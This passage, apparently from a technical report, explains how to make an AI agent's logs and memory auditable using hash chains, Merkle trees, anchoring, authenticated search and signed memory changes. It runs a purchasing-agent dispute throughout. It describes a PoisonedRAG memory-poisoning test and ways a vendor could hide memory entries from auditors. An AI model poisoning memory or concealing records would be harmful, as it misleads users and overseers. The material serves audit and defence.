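| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | Low | If someone has copied it |
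| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing | Anyone with the content and proof | Medium | The root survives |

The researchers tested only the blockchain, so the comparison rests on analysis. It is also slightly too favourable to the blockchain, because the parties still have to agree on the address from which the recorder publishes its roots. In the paper, the operator announces this address separately, for example in a signed document. A vendor could give the customer one address and the auditor another, and publish a different branch from each. If both parties use the same address, a second anchor for the same epoch is evidence of misconduct. The table also leaves out witnesses, which would reduce the need to trust a transparency log's operator.

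Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. For a customer and vendor with an agreed auditor, they say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The customer in the pump dispute could choose either, or use signed heads and a few witnesses.

#### What the tests measured

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a transaction. A production system could do this in the background. These tests used artificial workloads, but five recordings of SWE-agent, containing only 38 events, showed a similar pattern.

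Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation needed for 100 transactions on a test network and assumed typical prices. Shorter epochs cost more but leave fewer events unprotected. If the agent produces one event per second, epochs of 10 events cost $22.95 on the cheaper network and close every 10 seconds, while epochs of 1,000 cost 23 cents and close about every 17 minutes.

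Plain logging exposed none of the edits, deletions or reorderings that the researchers made at ten positions in a synthetic log. A hash chain alone detected all the reorderings and 90% of the edits and deletions. It missed those at the last event, which has no later entry to check it against. Randomly chosen positions would include the last event far less often, so 90% isn't a general detection rate. Adding Merkle trees raised the rate to 100% for all three kinds of change. Forks went undetected until the researchers added anchoring, which caught all ten.

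These results mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The simulated forger left later hashes unchanged. A vendor could recompute the chain and the trees, and then only the anchor would expose the change. In the fork test, the researchers compared a second branch with the anchors of the first. Different entries give different roots, so any correctly written verifier would detect the mismatch.

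#### What an anchor leaves exposed

The threat model assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some point and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim to protect only entries written before the break-in, and only if the anchors remain available, the verifier's keys and monitoring are secure, or someone holds an earlier copy of the log elsewhere. Without such a copy, the attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor.

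A dishonest vendor is a harder case because it controls the machine from the start. It can edit m5 any time before publishing the root, and it can delay publication to give itself more time. Someone outside the vendor has to watch for late anchors. Closing epochs by event count alone also works poorly for a quiet agent. The purchasing agent wrote eight entries in a week, so at that rate an epoch of 100 would take about three months to fill. The recorder should close an epoch after a fixed time, such as an hour, even if it isn't full.

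Anchoring doesn't preserve the log. If the vendor loses m5, or deletes it and blames a disk failure, the root still shows that the vendor committed to something, but nobody can recover m5 from the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave storage to a separate agreement between the parties. The parties then need a way to check that whoever stores the log still has all of it.

### Finding where two copies differ

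If the root of a copy doesn't match the signed head, comparing its tree with that of a good copy will locate the error without sending either log. Suppose the customer's copy matches the head but the auditor's has a damaged m5. They compare hashes from the top down:

1. The roots differ.
2. The hashes for m0 to m3 match, but those for m4 to m7 differ.
3. The hashes for m4 and m5 together differ, but those for m6 and m7 match.
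4. The hashes for m4 match, but those for m5 differ.

The customer has to send only seven hashes and then m5 itself. In a log of a million entries, finding one damaged entry takes at most 41 hashes, one for the root and two for each of the 20 levels below it. The saving shrinks as the number of differences grows, and if most entries differ, resending the whole log is quicker.

A missing entry can produce more differences than a damaged one. If the auditor's copy has lost m3 and the later entries have moved up, every position from m3 onwards differs. The auditor can still find m3 by following the leftmost difference at each level. Once the auditor restores that entry, the rest match again. If one copy is shorter because it is older, the parties should compare trees built over only the entries that both claim to have.

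This method finds the disputed entry but doesn't show who changed it. A copy that matches a head signed by the vendor contains what the vendor committed to. If the two copies differ and each matches a signed head of size 8, the vendor has forked the log.

### Checking possession by sampling

Recomputing the root requires every entry, which is inconvenient if an archive holds the log and the auditor has only the signed head. The auditor can instead choose positions at random and ask for those entries with their inclusion proofs. The archive can't answer correctly if it kept only the hashes, because the auditor hashes each entry to check its proof. The positions must also be unpredictable to the archive, or it could keep just those entries.

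If a fraction f of the log's blocks is missing or damaged, the chance that c random checks find at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of a log's entries are damaged, checking 460 entries at random has a 99% chance of finding damage, however large the log is. For a log of a million 512-byte entries, the auditor downloads about 530 kB, including the proofs, instead of 512 MB.

Sampling is much worse at finding a single missing entry. With one entry missing from a million, 460 checks have a 0.046% chance of finding it. Repeating the test every month for ten years raises the chance to only about 5%. Random checks are therefore suited to detecting accidental loss, such as from a failing disk, which may damage many blocks, but a vendor can hide a payment by removing only m5. An auditor who suspects deliberate removal should read the whole log, or at least request every payment listed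 in the bank statement.

Error-correcting codes can make sampling more effective. Before handing over the log, the customer encodes it with enough redundant blocks that any 80% of them are enough to reconstruct it. To make m5 unrecoverable, the archive would have to lose more than 20% of the blocks, and 21 random checks would have a 99% chance of detecting a loss that large. This works only if the code spreads each entry's information across the whole log. If the customer encoded small sections separately, the archive could destroy one section while losing only a small share of the blocks.

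### Proving that several copies exist

Suppose the archive has promised to keep three copies of the log so that one failure can't destroy it. If the copies are identical, the auditor can't tell whether the archive has three or only one, because the archive can use the same file to answer questions about all of them.

The customer can prevent this by encrypting each copy with a different key before handing it over. The three files then have different bytes and different roots, which the auditor records. To test the second copy, the auditor requests random blocks and checks them against the second root. An archive that has only the first file can't produce those blocks, since it doesn't have the keys to convert one file into another.

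The customer must store the keys separately from the archive but be able to find them when restoring the log. It should also check the original log against a signed head before encrypting it, or all three encrypted copies may be incomplete.

Even three correct answers don't show that the copies are in different places, since the archive could store all three files on one disk. If the auditor queries each site from a nearby computer and sets a short time limit, a reply from far away will arrive too late. This test gives some evidence of separate locations, but two files in the same building would still pass if both were supposed to be in that city.

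## Proving the current memory and the completeness of a search

A log that matches its signed head contains everything the recorder wrote, but it doesn't show directly what was in the agent's memory when the agent acted. Suppose the customer lowers the approval limit in m0 from €10,000 to €5,000, and the recorder logs the change as m8. The vendor can still supply a valid inclusion proof for m0, because m0 stays in the log. An auditor who saw only that proof would wrongly conclude that a later payment of €8,000 needed no approval.

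To find the limit in force, the auditor would have to search the log for the latest change to that limit. For this reason, *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) adds a separate lookup structure to its design for a public registry built on a log. An agent also rarely reads its whole memory. A search picks a few entries for the prompt, and an entry it leaves out influences the agent no more than a deleted one.

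### A dictionary with a single root

An authenticated dictionary stores the current value for each key and has one root hash that depends on every key and value. A key might be "approval limit" and its value "€5,000". If an agent keeps its memory as files, each key can be a file's path and its value the file's contents.

A common design is the sparse Merkle tree. It has a leaf for every possible hash of a key, or 2²⁵⁶ leaves with SHA-256, and a key's hash determines which leaf holds the key's value. Nearly all the leaves are empty. An empty leaf has a fixed value, e, that no real entry can have, so the software can compute the hash of any empty part of the tree in advance and never has to build that part.

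A proof that a key is present works like an inclusion proof in a log. A proof that a key is absent is an inclusion proof for an empty leaf. To see this on a small scale, suppose hashes had only three bits, which gives eight leaves, and the dictionary had three keys:

| Leaf | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | approval limit | €5,000 |
| 011 | quote, supplier A | €11,800 |
| 110 | quote, supplier B | €13,100 |

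The vendor claims that the agent had no quote from supplier C. The auditor hashes the key "quote, supplier C" and gets 101. The vendor supplies n11, the node above leaves 110 and 111, and n0, the node above the four leaves that start with 0. The auditor then computes:

1. n10 = H(0x01 || e || e)
2. n1 = H(0x01 || n10 || n11)
3. root = H(0x01 || n0 || n1)

If the result equals the dictionary's root, leaf 101 is empty and the dictionary has no value for that key.

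*F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for website certificates, calculates that a proof in a full-size tree has 256 hashes, or 8 kB. Most are hashes of empty parts of the tree, which the vendor can leave out because their values are already known. With 10,000 entries, about 14 hashes remain, and the proof is roughly 500 bytes, including the flags that mark the omitted hashes.

An absence proof covers only the exact key. If the agent had filed the quote under "supplier C, pumps", it would be stored at a different leaf, and the proof would still verify. Models choose file names freely, so the recorder should build keys by a fixed rule, for example from a supplier number and a document type.

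### Rebuilding the dictionary from the log

A dictionary root fixes the memory's contents at one moment, but a vendor could drop m7 from the dictionary and compute a new root. To expose this, the recorder can log every change to the memory together with the dictionary root that results from it. A signed head of the log then commits the vendor to every dictionary root so far. The auditor can check them all:

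1. Check the copy of the log against a signed head.
2. Start with an empty dictionary.
3. Apply the logged changes in order.
4. After each change, compare the computed root with the logged one.

The first mismatch shows where the dictionary diverged from the log. If every root matches, the last one commits to the current memory, and the auditor can compare it with the store the agent is using.

The comparison requires that the same contents always give the same root, a property that *Rollerchain, a Blockchain With Safely Pruneable Full Blocks* (2016) calls set-uniqueness. A sparse Merkle tree has this property because a key's hash alone determines the position of its leaf. The shape of some other search trees depends on the order in which entries were added, so a dictionary restored from a backup could have a different root even with the same contents.

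An auditor can also check a single change without replaying the log. For the new approval limit, the vendor supplies the hashes beside the path from that leaf to the root. The auditor combines them with the old value, €10,000, to get the old root, and with the new value, €5,000, to get the new root. If both roots match those in the log, only the approval limit changed. A witness could check every change this way without storing the memory, but it would need to see either the values or their hashes.

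### The precedent in messaging apps

Messaging services use authenticated dictionaries on a large scale in key transparency systems. An app that encrypts a message has to ask the service for the recipient's public key, and a dishonest service could supply its own key and read the message. In CONIKS, a design from 2015, the service keeps a dictionary from usernames to keys and signs its root at regular intervals. Each signed root includes the hash of the previous one. The app regularly checks its own user's entry, and comparing roots with other parties exposes a fork. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced systems of this kind in 2023.

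Key transparency works well because each user's device knows what the user's key should be. Some entries in an agent's memory can be checked in a similar way, by someone who knows what they should say. The customer knows its approval limit and could have software request a proof of it every evening. Supplier A could do the same for its quote if the vendor allowed it. But nobody outside the vendor knows what the agent's note in m7 should say, so the auditor has to check derived memories by rebuilding the dictionary from the log.

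CONIKS also stops people from using proofs to test guesses about who uses the service, because the service computes each leaf with a secret key and proves that it did so correctly. An agent's memory needs similar protection if its lookup keys contain the names of clients or patients.

### All entries about one supplier

Hashing the keys scatters related entries across the tree, so a sparse Merkle tree is a poor way to find everything the agent knew about supplier A. For that, the vendor can keep a second Merkle tree with its leaves sorted by label. The eight original entries would appear in this order:

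| Position | Label | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | customer | m0, approval rule |
| 1 | customer | m1, approved suppliers |
| 2 | supplier A | m2, quote |
| 3 | supplier A | m4, order |
| 4 | supplier A | m5, payment |
| 5 | supplier A | m6, delivery note |
| 6 | supplier A | m7, agent's note on short deliveries |
| 7 | supplier B | m3, quote |

Each leaf is H(0x00 || label || H(entry)), which lets the vendor reveal a label without revealing the entry. The auditor asks for everything about supplier A, and the vendor returns the five entries at positions 2 to 6. It also returns the labels and entry hashes at positions 1 and 7, and the leaf hash at position 0. The auditor computes the root from these eight leaves and compares it with the committed root. The labels at positions 1 and 7 are "customer" and "supplier B", which come before and after "supplier A" alphabetically. The vendor has returned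 every entry between those two positions, so the answer is complete.

If the vendor withheld m7, nothing would fill position 6 and the auditor couldn't reproduce the root. In a tree of a million entries, the proof needs at most about 40 hashes, 20 for each edge of the range, plus the entries in that range.

The same method proves that there are no matching entries. As *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes, the vendor shows the records immediately before and after where a match would be. If these two records are next to each other in the tree, there is no match. Supplier C would come after the last leaf, with no record following it, so the tree also needs a permanent marker at each end.

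This proof fails if the leaves aren't sorted. A vendor that built the tree with m7 after supplier B's quote could return four entries, show "supplier B" as the next label, and appear to have left nothing out. An auditor who rebuilds the tree from the log will notice. An authenticated search tree protects against this without a full rebuild. According to *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, this structure removes the need to trust whoever keeps the entries in order. Each internal node commits to a label that separates its left side from its right, and the verifier checks each left or right turn against these labels on the way down. The vendor can still misplace m7, but then it can't produce a valid proof that m7 is present either. If the agent's software accepts only entries with valid proofs, a misplaced entry is hidden from the agent as well as the auditor.

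The labels are a weaker point than the tree. The delivery note in m6 records only that 38 pumps arrived. If the agent had filed it under "deliveries", the vendor's answer about supplier A would omit it and still pass the completeness check. The list of approved suppliers in m1 presumably names supplier A too, but is labelled "customer". The recorder can reduce such gaps by taking labels from structured data, such as the supplier number in a purchase order, and by filing an entry under several labels.

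### Searching by meaning

Agents often search by similarity of meaning instead. An embedding model turns the query and each entry into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the software looks for the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "Can we rely on supplier A?" should find m7, the note on short deliveries, even though the two share few words.

Such vectors can't be sorted in one order that keeps all similar entries together, so no two adjacent entries enclose the answer. For data with few dimensions, software can divide the space into regions and prove that the unsearched regions contain nothing closer to the query. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026) that this takes too many computing resources to be practical for the vectors that embedding models produce.

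If a memory is small enough, as many agents' memories probably are, the auditor can compare the query with every entry. Ten thousand vectors of 1,024 numbers take up about 41 MB, and a laptop can compare them all with a query in well under a second. If the auditor has a complete copy and recomputes the vectors from the text, the comparison shows that no entry with a closer vector was withheld.

Large collections use an approximate search, which examines only a fraction of the entries. The most widely used index, HNSW, is a graph that links each entry to some similar ones. A search starts at a fixed entry and moves to linked entries that are closer to the query, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. It stops when the list is full and the nearest unexplored candidate is farther from the query than everything on it. Even when run honestly, a search can miss the best match because none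 of the entries it explored led there.

A vendor therefore can't prove that an approximate search found the best entries. It can prove a narrower statement:

R = Search(G, q, s) and c = Commit(G)

R is the list of results, G the index, q the query's vector, s the search settings, and c the vendor's previously published commitment to the index. If the proof is valid, the vendor didn't stop the search early, change the ranking or use a different index.

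The vendor could still hide m7 without making this statement false. It could leave m7 out of the index, give it a false vector far from any likely query, or build a graph in which no other entry links to it. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), a proof system for HNSW, guarantees a correct result only for the committed index and leaves it to other techniques to check whether the index is well built. Zhou and colleagues assume that an honest owner builds the index and an untrusted company hosts it. That assumption doesn't fit a vendor that does both.

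An auditor can close these gaps by rebuilding the index from the dictionary and comparing commitments. This requires the same embedding model, the same order of insertion and the same random choices, since HNSW assigns entries to its upper layers at random. The vendor should therefore log the random seed and a hash of the embedding model's weights. If an outside company runs the embedding model and doesn't release the weights, the auditor can't check that the vectors were computed from the text. The query's vector needs the same check. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which proves searches on published snapshots of a database, takes the query's vector as given and leaves proving its computation to separate proof systems for neural networks.

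### What verifiable vector search costs

The most direct method is to let the customer repeat the search. The vendor puts every entry of the graph, with its vector and links, under a Merkle root. For each query, the vendor sends all the entries the search visited, with their proofs. The customer reruns the search on them and rejects the result if the search reaches an entry the vendor didn't send.

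This takes a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues measured 77.61 MB for one query on about a million text vectors of 3,072 numbers each, and 93.1% of that was vectors. Their system, VIDA, replaces the vectors with short commitments and one combined proof that the vendor calculated the distances correctly. It also arranges the Merkle tree so that entries linked in the graph are close together, which shortens the proofs. At the highest accuracy tested on this dataset, VIDA was 6.6 times as fast as an earlier system that sends the vectors. Over a simulated 4G connection, a query took 0.63 seconds including verification, compared with 16.7 seconds for the earlier system. But preparing the index took 5.5 times as long on average.

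VIDA reveals part of the index to the customer, which may be unacceptable if the vendor keeps several customers' data in one index. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data. However, such proofs suit fixed sequences of arithmetic, and each step of an HNSW search depends on the results of the last.

Qiu and colleagues avoid HNSW for this reason. Their system, V3DB, divides the vectors into clusters of equal capacity, searches the few clusters nearest the query and compares compressed versions of the vectors. The compression reduces accuracy. Avramov and colleagues keep HNSW but rewrite it to run for a fixed number of steps with a candidate list of fixed size. They prove that the rewritten search returns the same results as the original if the step limit is high enough. Most of the work that depends on the size of the index happens once,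 in advance.

The table gives the time to produce one proof. Accuracy is the share of queries for which the search returned the true nearest vector.

| System | Vectors in the index | Numbers per vector | Proof time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | Above 90% |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | Above 90% |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | Above 90% |
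| V3DB, faster setting | 1 million | 128 | 6.4 s | 45% |
| V3DB, more accurate setting | 1 million | 128 | 29.2 s | 50% |
| V3DB, faster setting | 1 million | 960 | 13.4 s | 15% |
| V3DB, more accurate setting | 1 million | 960 | 263.9 s | 19% |

The times aren't strictly comparable because Atlas ran on 96 processor cores and V3DB on 256. V3DB is more accurate than the last column suggests when an agent retrieves many entries at once. With 128 numbers per vector, the true nearest vector was among the first 100 results for 87% to 96% of queries. Checking an Atlas proof took at most 71 milliseconds for the shorter vectors and 1.94 seconds for those with 960 numbers.

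Vector length affects Atlas far more than the number of entries does, which matters for agents because text embeddings tend to be long. In a test of question answering with retrieved text, Avramov and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per proof at their most accurate setting. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100, depending on the dataset. An agent that searches its memory at every step would hardly be able to wait for each proof, but it could keep working while another machine produced them.

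Qiu and colleagues suggest producing a proof only when someone disputes a result. This suits a customer who questions a few searches a year. The vendor has to keep the old index for as long as a dispute might arise, and the customer needs to know which index was current when the search ran. Qiu and colleagues leave that to an outside record, such as a transparency log.

Frequent changes are harder to handle because V3DB has to prepare the index again for every new snapshot. This took between 39 seconds and 76 minutes for a million vectors, while an agent may write to its memory every few seconds. A practical compromise would be to commit to a new index each night and compare every query with all the entries written since then. The vendor would have to prove both parts of the search, or reveal the new entries for the customer to check directly.

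### Receipts for what the agent retrieved

A retrieval receipt is a signed record of one search. It should contain the query, the search settings, the commitment to the index, the dictionary root and the hashes of the returned entries in order. Producing one takes a few hashes and a signature, so the recorder can log a receipt for every search. Together with inclusion proofs for the returned entries, a receipt shows that those entries were part of the memory and prevents the vendor from later claiming that the agent saw something else.

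A receipt doesn't show that the search returned everything it should have. Suppose the agent searches for supplier A's reliability before placing a second order, and the vendor's software returns m2 and m5 but suppresses m7. The receipt is still valid, because m2 and m5 are real entries and the agent did receive them. Saidi (2026), whose memory system *MutMem* issues such receipts, therefore distinguishes verifying the recalled entries from auditing the whole memory.

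With the receipt, the auditor can still investigate the omission by rebuilding the memory as it was at that dictionary root, embedding the logged query and repeating the search. If m7 ranks first in a full comparison and the stated algorithm finds it, the vendor returned a false result. If the algorithm misses it, the vendor may have run the search honestly, because at 90% accuracy the algorithm misses the top entry for one query in ten. A vendor that wanted to hide m7 could also try several random seeds and publish an index in which the search tends to miss it. Fixing the seed before the entries exist, or deriving it from a value the vendor can't control, would prevent this.

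Important facts shouldn't depend on an approximate search. The agent's software can fetch the approval limit by its exact key and all entries about a supplier by label, with proofs that nothing is missing. It can then use similarity search only for the rest. Even then, software between the search and the model could drop an entry, for example to keep the prompt short. The recorder should also log a hash of the final prompt and keep its text, so that the auditor can check whether m7 reached the model.

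## Correcting, summarising and deleting memories

A purchasing agent's memory should change when the customer lowers the approval limit from €10,000 to €5,000, but it is tampering if someone at the vendor later raises the limit without permission. Both changes replace one number with another, so the auditor needs a record of who made each change and what it replaced to tell them apart.

### Signed changes

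The recorder can log a signed transition for every change to the memory store. For the approval limit, it would contain:

- the name of the entry that changes
- hashes of the old and new values
- the hash of the previous transition for the same entry
- the signature of whoever authorised the change

The old limit stays in the log as m0. To check the current one, the auditor follows the transitions from first to last, confirming that each signature is valid and that each transition's old value matches the new value of the one before it. The last new value should match the one in the store. If someone edits the store directly, there is no transition for the change, so this last comparison fails. If two transitions name the same predecessor, the history has forked.

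The parties still have to agree on who may sign which changes. If the vendor's key is enough to change the approval limit, the vendor can raise it to €50,000 and the change will pass as authorised. Changes to the customer's rules should therefore need the customer's signature, while the recorder's key is enough for the agent's own notes.

### MutMem

MutMem (Saidi, August 2026) gives each memory a retrieval weight, a number that affects how often the agent retrieves it, and uses signed transitions to change that weight. MutMem never rewrites a memory's text. A correction adds a new version and keeps the old one.

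The weight can range from 0.1 to 3.0. When a memory turns out to be helpful or misleading, MutMem records a signed outcome of +1 or −1. It then computes

j = tanh(sum of all outcomes so far)

new weight = old weight × exp(0.2 × j)

The function tanh keeps j between −1 and 1. A single bad outcome lowers a memory's weight from 1.000 to 0.859. If a good outcome follows, the sum is zero, so MutMem logs the outcome and leaves the weight at 0.859.

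Each change of weight has two commitments:

μ(i) = H(C(i) || μ(i−1) || nonce || time)

t(i) = H(label || company || memory || old weight || new weight || μ(i))

C(i) is the hash of the full record of the change, the nonce is a value used only once, and the label is fixed text that identifies the hash's purpose. The first commitment places the change in the memory's history, after the event whose hash is μ(i−1). The second ties the change to one company, one memory and one pair of weights, so nobody can reuse the signature for a different change. A component called the housekeeper signs the record behind the first commitment and then signs the second. Another hash chain links the weight changes in order.

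To prevent forks, the database accepts only one first change per memory and at most one successor to each change. It also rejects a change whose old weight differs from the current weight. But a vendor that runs the database could keep a second database for the auditor, so the customer and auditor would still have to compare signed heads.

Saidi measured 20 changes on one machine. They took a median of 4.865 milliseconds and used an average of 966.35 bytes each, excluding database indexes, so a thousand changes need about 1 MB. Saidi didn't compare them with an unsigned version, so we can't tell how much of the time was spent on cryptography.

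In the tamper tests, MutMem rejected direct edits, forks, out-of-range weights, changes based on an outdated weight, and signatures copied from another memory or company. Saidi then altered the database itself, changing a link in the chain, a signature, a current weight and the record of which key had signed. The verifier detected all four changes. These tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but they don't cover a vendor that holds the housekeeper's key. Such a vendor could lower the weight of m7, the note on short deliveries, to 0.1 by signing a series of bad outcomes. The note would still be in the store but might never reach the prompt.

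#### The poisoning tests

Saidi also adapted PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages to make a model give an answer the attacker chose. The test had 100 questions with five false passages each. MutMem stored all 500 passages with valid signatures, since a valid signature does not show that a text is true.

A separate detector attached signed labels such as "poison likely" to the passages without changing their text. It looked for several passages from one session that shared an unusual opening phrased like a question, so it could label the first passage of each group only after others had arrived. By the end, it had given that label to all 500 false passages and to four of 18,808 genuine ones.

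| | Questions with a false passage among the five retrieved | Correct answers without the attack | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ignored | 94 of 100 | 71% | 40% |
| Labels used | 0 of 100 | 68% | 65% |

The labels worked on this attack, but Saidi had tuned the detector on the same 100 questions, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. An attacker who varied the openings might well avoid detection.

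MutMem is the work of one independent researcher, Saidi. An AI model judged the answers, and Saidi, who found no outside reviewer, checked 200 of them alone, without knowing which came from attacked memories. Saidi agreed with the AI judge on 193 and marked the other seven correct where the judge had marked them wrong. Until someone else repeats the tests, the results are best read as evidence that the design can be built and runs quickly.

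### Removing content without breaking the log

In ordinary operation, MutMem can't delete individual entries. The only deletion it allows is destroying the whole database and signing a receipt. If the finance manager asked the vendor to remove their name from m5, the vendor would have to erase the agent's entire memory.

A log can allow single deletions if its designers prepare for them. Instead of placing the payment's text in the tree, the recorder stores the text separately and logs a commitment to it. Let x5 be the text and r5 a random value of 32 bytes:

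c5 = H(r5 || x5)

m5 = "entry 5, payment, c5"

h5 = H(0x00 || m5)

To remove the content, everyone who holds x5 and r5 deletes both. The short record m5 stays in the log. The recorder then appends a tombstone, a permanent entry stating when the content of entry 5 was removed, on what grounds and on whose authority. If the change to the approval limit was m8, the tombstone is m9.

The auditor can still check the original eight entries against the head the vendor signed at size 8. h5 depends only on the short record m5, not on x5, so h5 and the root h07 are the same as before the deletion. The new head covers ten entries, and its root is H(0x01 || h07 || h89), where h89 is the node above m8 and m9. The log has only grown, and the auditor can see that one text is missing and why.

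A vendor could misuse this to get rid of an awkward payment record. The tombstone should therefore carry a signature from someone with no interest in hiding the payment, such as the customer's data protection officer, and the auditor should treat missing content without a valid tombstone as tampering. Committing to each field separately also lets the vendor erase the approver's name while the amount and the supplier remain verifiable.

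Nobody can prove a deletion with hashes. An auditor who secretly keeps x5 and r5 can still prove what m5 contained. Someone who keeps the text but not r5 can still repeat the text but can no longer prove that it came from m5.

#### Why a bare hash may identify someone

The random value matters because people can guess personal data. Suppose the log held H(x5) without r5, and everything in x5 except the approver's name was known from the bank statement. If the customer has 500 employees, a reader can hash the text with each of the 500 names and see which result matches the logged hash. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, which a laptop computing a million hashes per second can try in about 17 minutes.

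Even if only the root is published, someone who has the other entries can test guesses for m5 by putting each one into the tree and comparing the result with the published root. If the commitment includes a secret random value r5, each guess would also need the right r5, which is infeasible to find.

#### Erasing a key

The text of m5 may also be in backups that are hard to edit. The vendor can prepare for this by encrypting each text with a separate key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest for sharing selected events, and committing to the encrypted version. Deleting a text's key then makes every encrypted copy of it unreadable, but the log can still be verified.

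This works only if every copy of the key is gone, including any in backups or given to the customer or auditor. The encryption must also stay secure for as long as anyone keeps the encrypted text. The vendor can avoid relying on the key alone by also deleting the encrypted text wherever it can reach it.

### Europe's guidance on blockchains

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data corrected and, in many cases, erased. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data needed for a legal claim, so the vendor could keep m5 while the payment is in dispute. Once the dispute ends, it needs another reason to keep the manager's name.

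The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines only partly cover ledgers that one organisation controls for its own use, but the EDPB notes that the same safeguards may be useful there. The GDPR applies to personal data in a vendor's private log whether or not the guidelines do.

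The general rule is to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if that conflicts with data protection principles, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), a trade-press account of the final text. Technical difficulty is no excuse for leaving data in place. The guidelines discuss three ways to protect data when a blockchain has to refer to it:

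| Method | What stays on the blockchain | What happens after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The encrypted data | Unreadable without the key, until someone breaks the encryption |
| Hash with a secret key or random value | The hash | The hash may stop identifying anyone, if nothing left elsewhere links it to a person |
| Commitment that perfectly hides the value | The commitment | Useless once the data and the secret value are gone |

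PPC Land reports that hashes without a secret value are generally too weak for a public blockchain, and that even a keyed hash still counts as personal data while the original exists off the chain. Deletion must also cover copies that other parties hold. A later entry can correct an earlier one by cancelling it, as in a signed transition. If the law requires the wrong data to be erased, the correction must also delete it.

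El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* describes destroying the decryption keys as one way to make a record anonymous. According to PPC Land's more cautious account, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines advise against putting even encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, because later erasure requests are hard to meet.

Someone with unlimited computing power could search for the values that fit the commitment c5, so it does not hide x5 perfectly. Pedersen commitments, an older scheme, do hide the text perfectly, because every possible text fits the commitment with some secret value. But with this scheme, a vendor with a large quantum computer could find a second text that fits and claim it was the original. For a private log, SHA-256 with a random value seems more sensible.

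Whether the leftover c5 is anonymous is a separate legal question. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) describes three tests in the board's draft guidelines on anonymisation: whether the data singles out one person's record, whether someone could link it to another record of that person, and whether it allows a meaningful inference about them. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data may be anonymous for a recipient but personal for the organisation that kept the means to identify people. So c5 might be anonymous for the auditor but personal for the vendor if the vendor still has r5 in a backup. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 30 October 2026.

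### Committing to a summary

Agents often replace several entries with a summary to save space. Suppose the purchasing agent condenses m2 to m6 into "Bought 40 pumps from supplier A for €11,800". The hash of this sentence proves that the agent wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the agent left out the delivery note, which recorded that only 38 pumps arrived.

The recorder can make such omissions possible to find by logging a commitment to:

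- the summary
- each entry that the summary replaces
- each entry that the model actually received
- the full prompt, including the instructions
- the model's name, version and settings

An auditor who doubts the summary can then ask for the sources, check them against their hashes and read them. If m6 is on the first list of entries but not the second, the vendor's software never showed the model the delivery note. If it is on both, the model read the note and left out the shortfall. The reason may be in the prompt, for example a request for prices only.

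This works only if the sources survive. If the agent deletes m6 after summarising it, the commitment proves that a source existed but not what it contained. The vendor should therefore move old entries to an archive and delete them only when a retention period ends. The model's version is also weaker evidence than the other items. A customer can hash a model that runs on its own machines, but for a hosted model the recorder can log only the name that the provider reports. Running the same model again may produce a different summary, so the auditor has to check the original summary against its sources.

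Important facts should not depend on a summary. Ordinary code can copy the quantities ordered and delivered into separate fields, and an auditor can repeat that step exactly.

### Conclusions that outlive their sources

A derived memory can also become wrong without anyone changing it. In m7, the agent noted that supplier A is cheaper. Suppose supplier B now corrects its quote from €13,100 to €11,500. The store has the latest quote and the latest version of the note, and both pass every integrity check, but the note's conclusion is out of date.

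*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) studies this problem in agents that pass plans to each other. It distinguishes three versions of each input: F, the version that the plan was based on; C, the version that the acting agent holds; and H, the current version according to whoever maintains it. A normal freshness check compares C with H. In the example, C and H are both the corrected quote, so the check passes even though F is the old quote.

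Their system, PlanFence, allows an action only if F = C = H for every input the application has declared relevant. Each stored plan links to the exact records it was based on. Before an important action, PlanFence follows these links back to the first record of each declared input and asks that input's owner for the current version. If the versions differ, the agent may make one new plan, which PlanFence also checks. PlanFence blocks the action if the versions differ again or a record is missing. The source list in a summary's commitment could serve as the same kind of link.

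In 30 workflows without such checks, three of the acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on one. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement and still took the wrong action. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treated it as motivation and tested the problem separately.

One test left an existing validator, S-Bus, unchanged and varied only the information it received. When a later agent inherited the plan, S-Bus detected none of 30 changed inputs from its own session log, but detected all 30 when given the plan's input versions. Its checking logic was adequate, but it had lacked a record of what the plan was based on. PlanFence recovered that record from the links and detected the change in 29 of 30 trials. The remaining trial failed to start.

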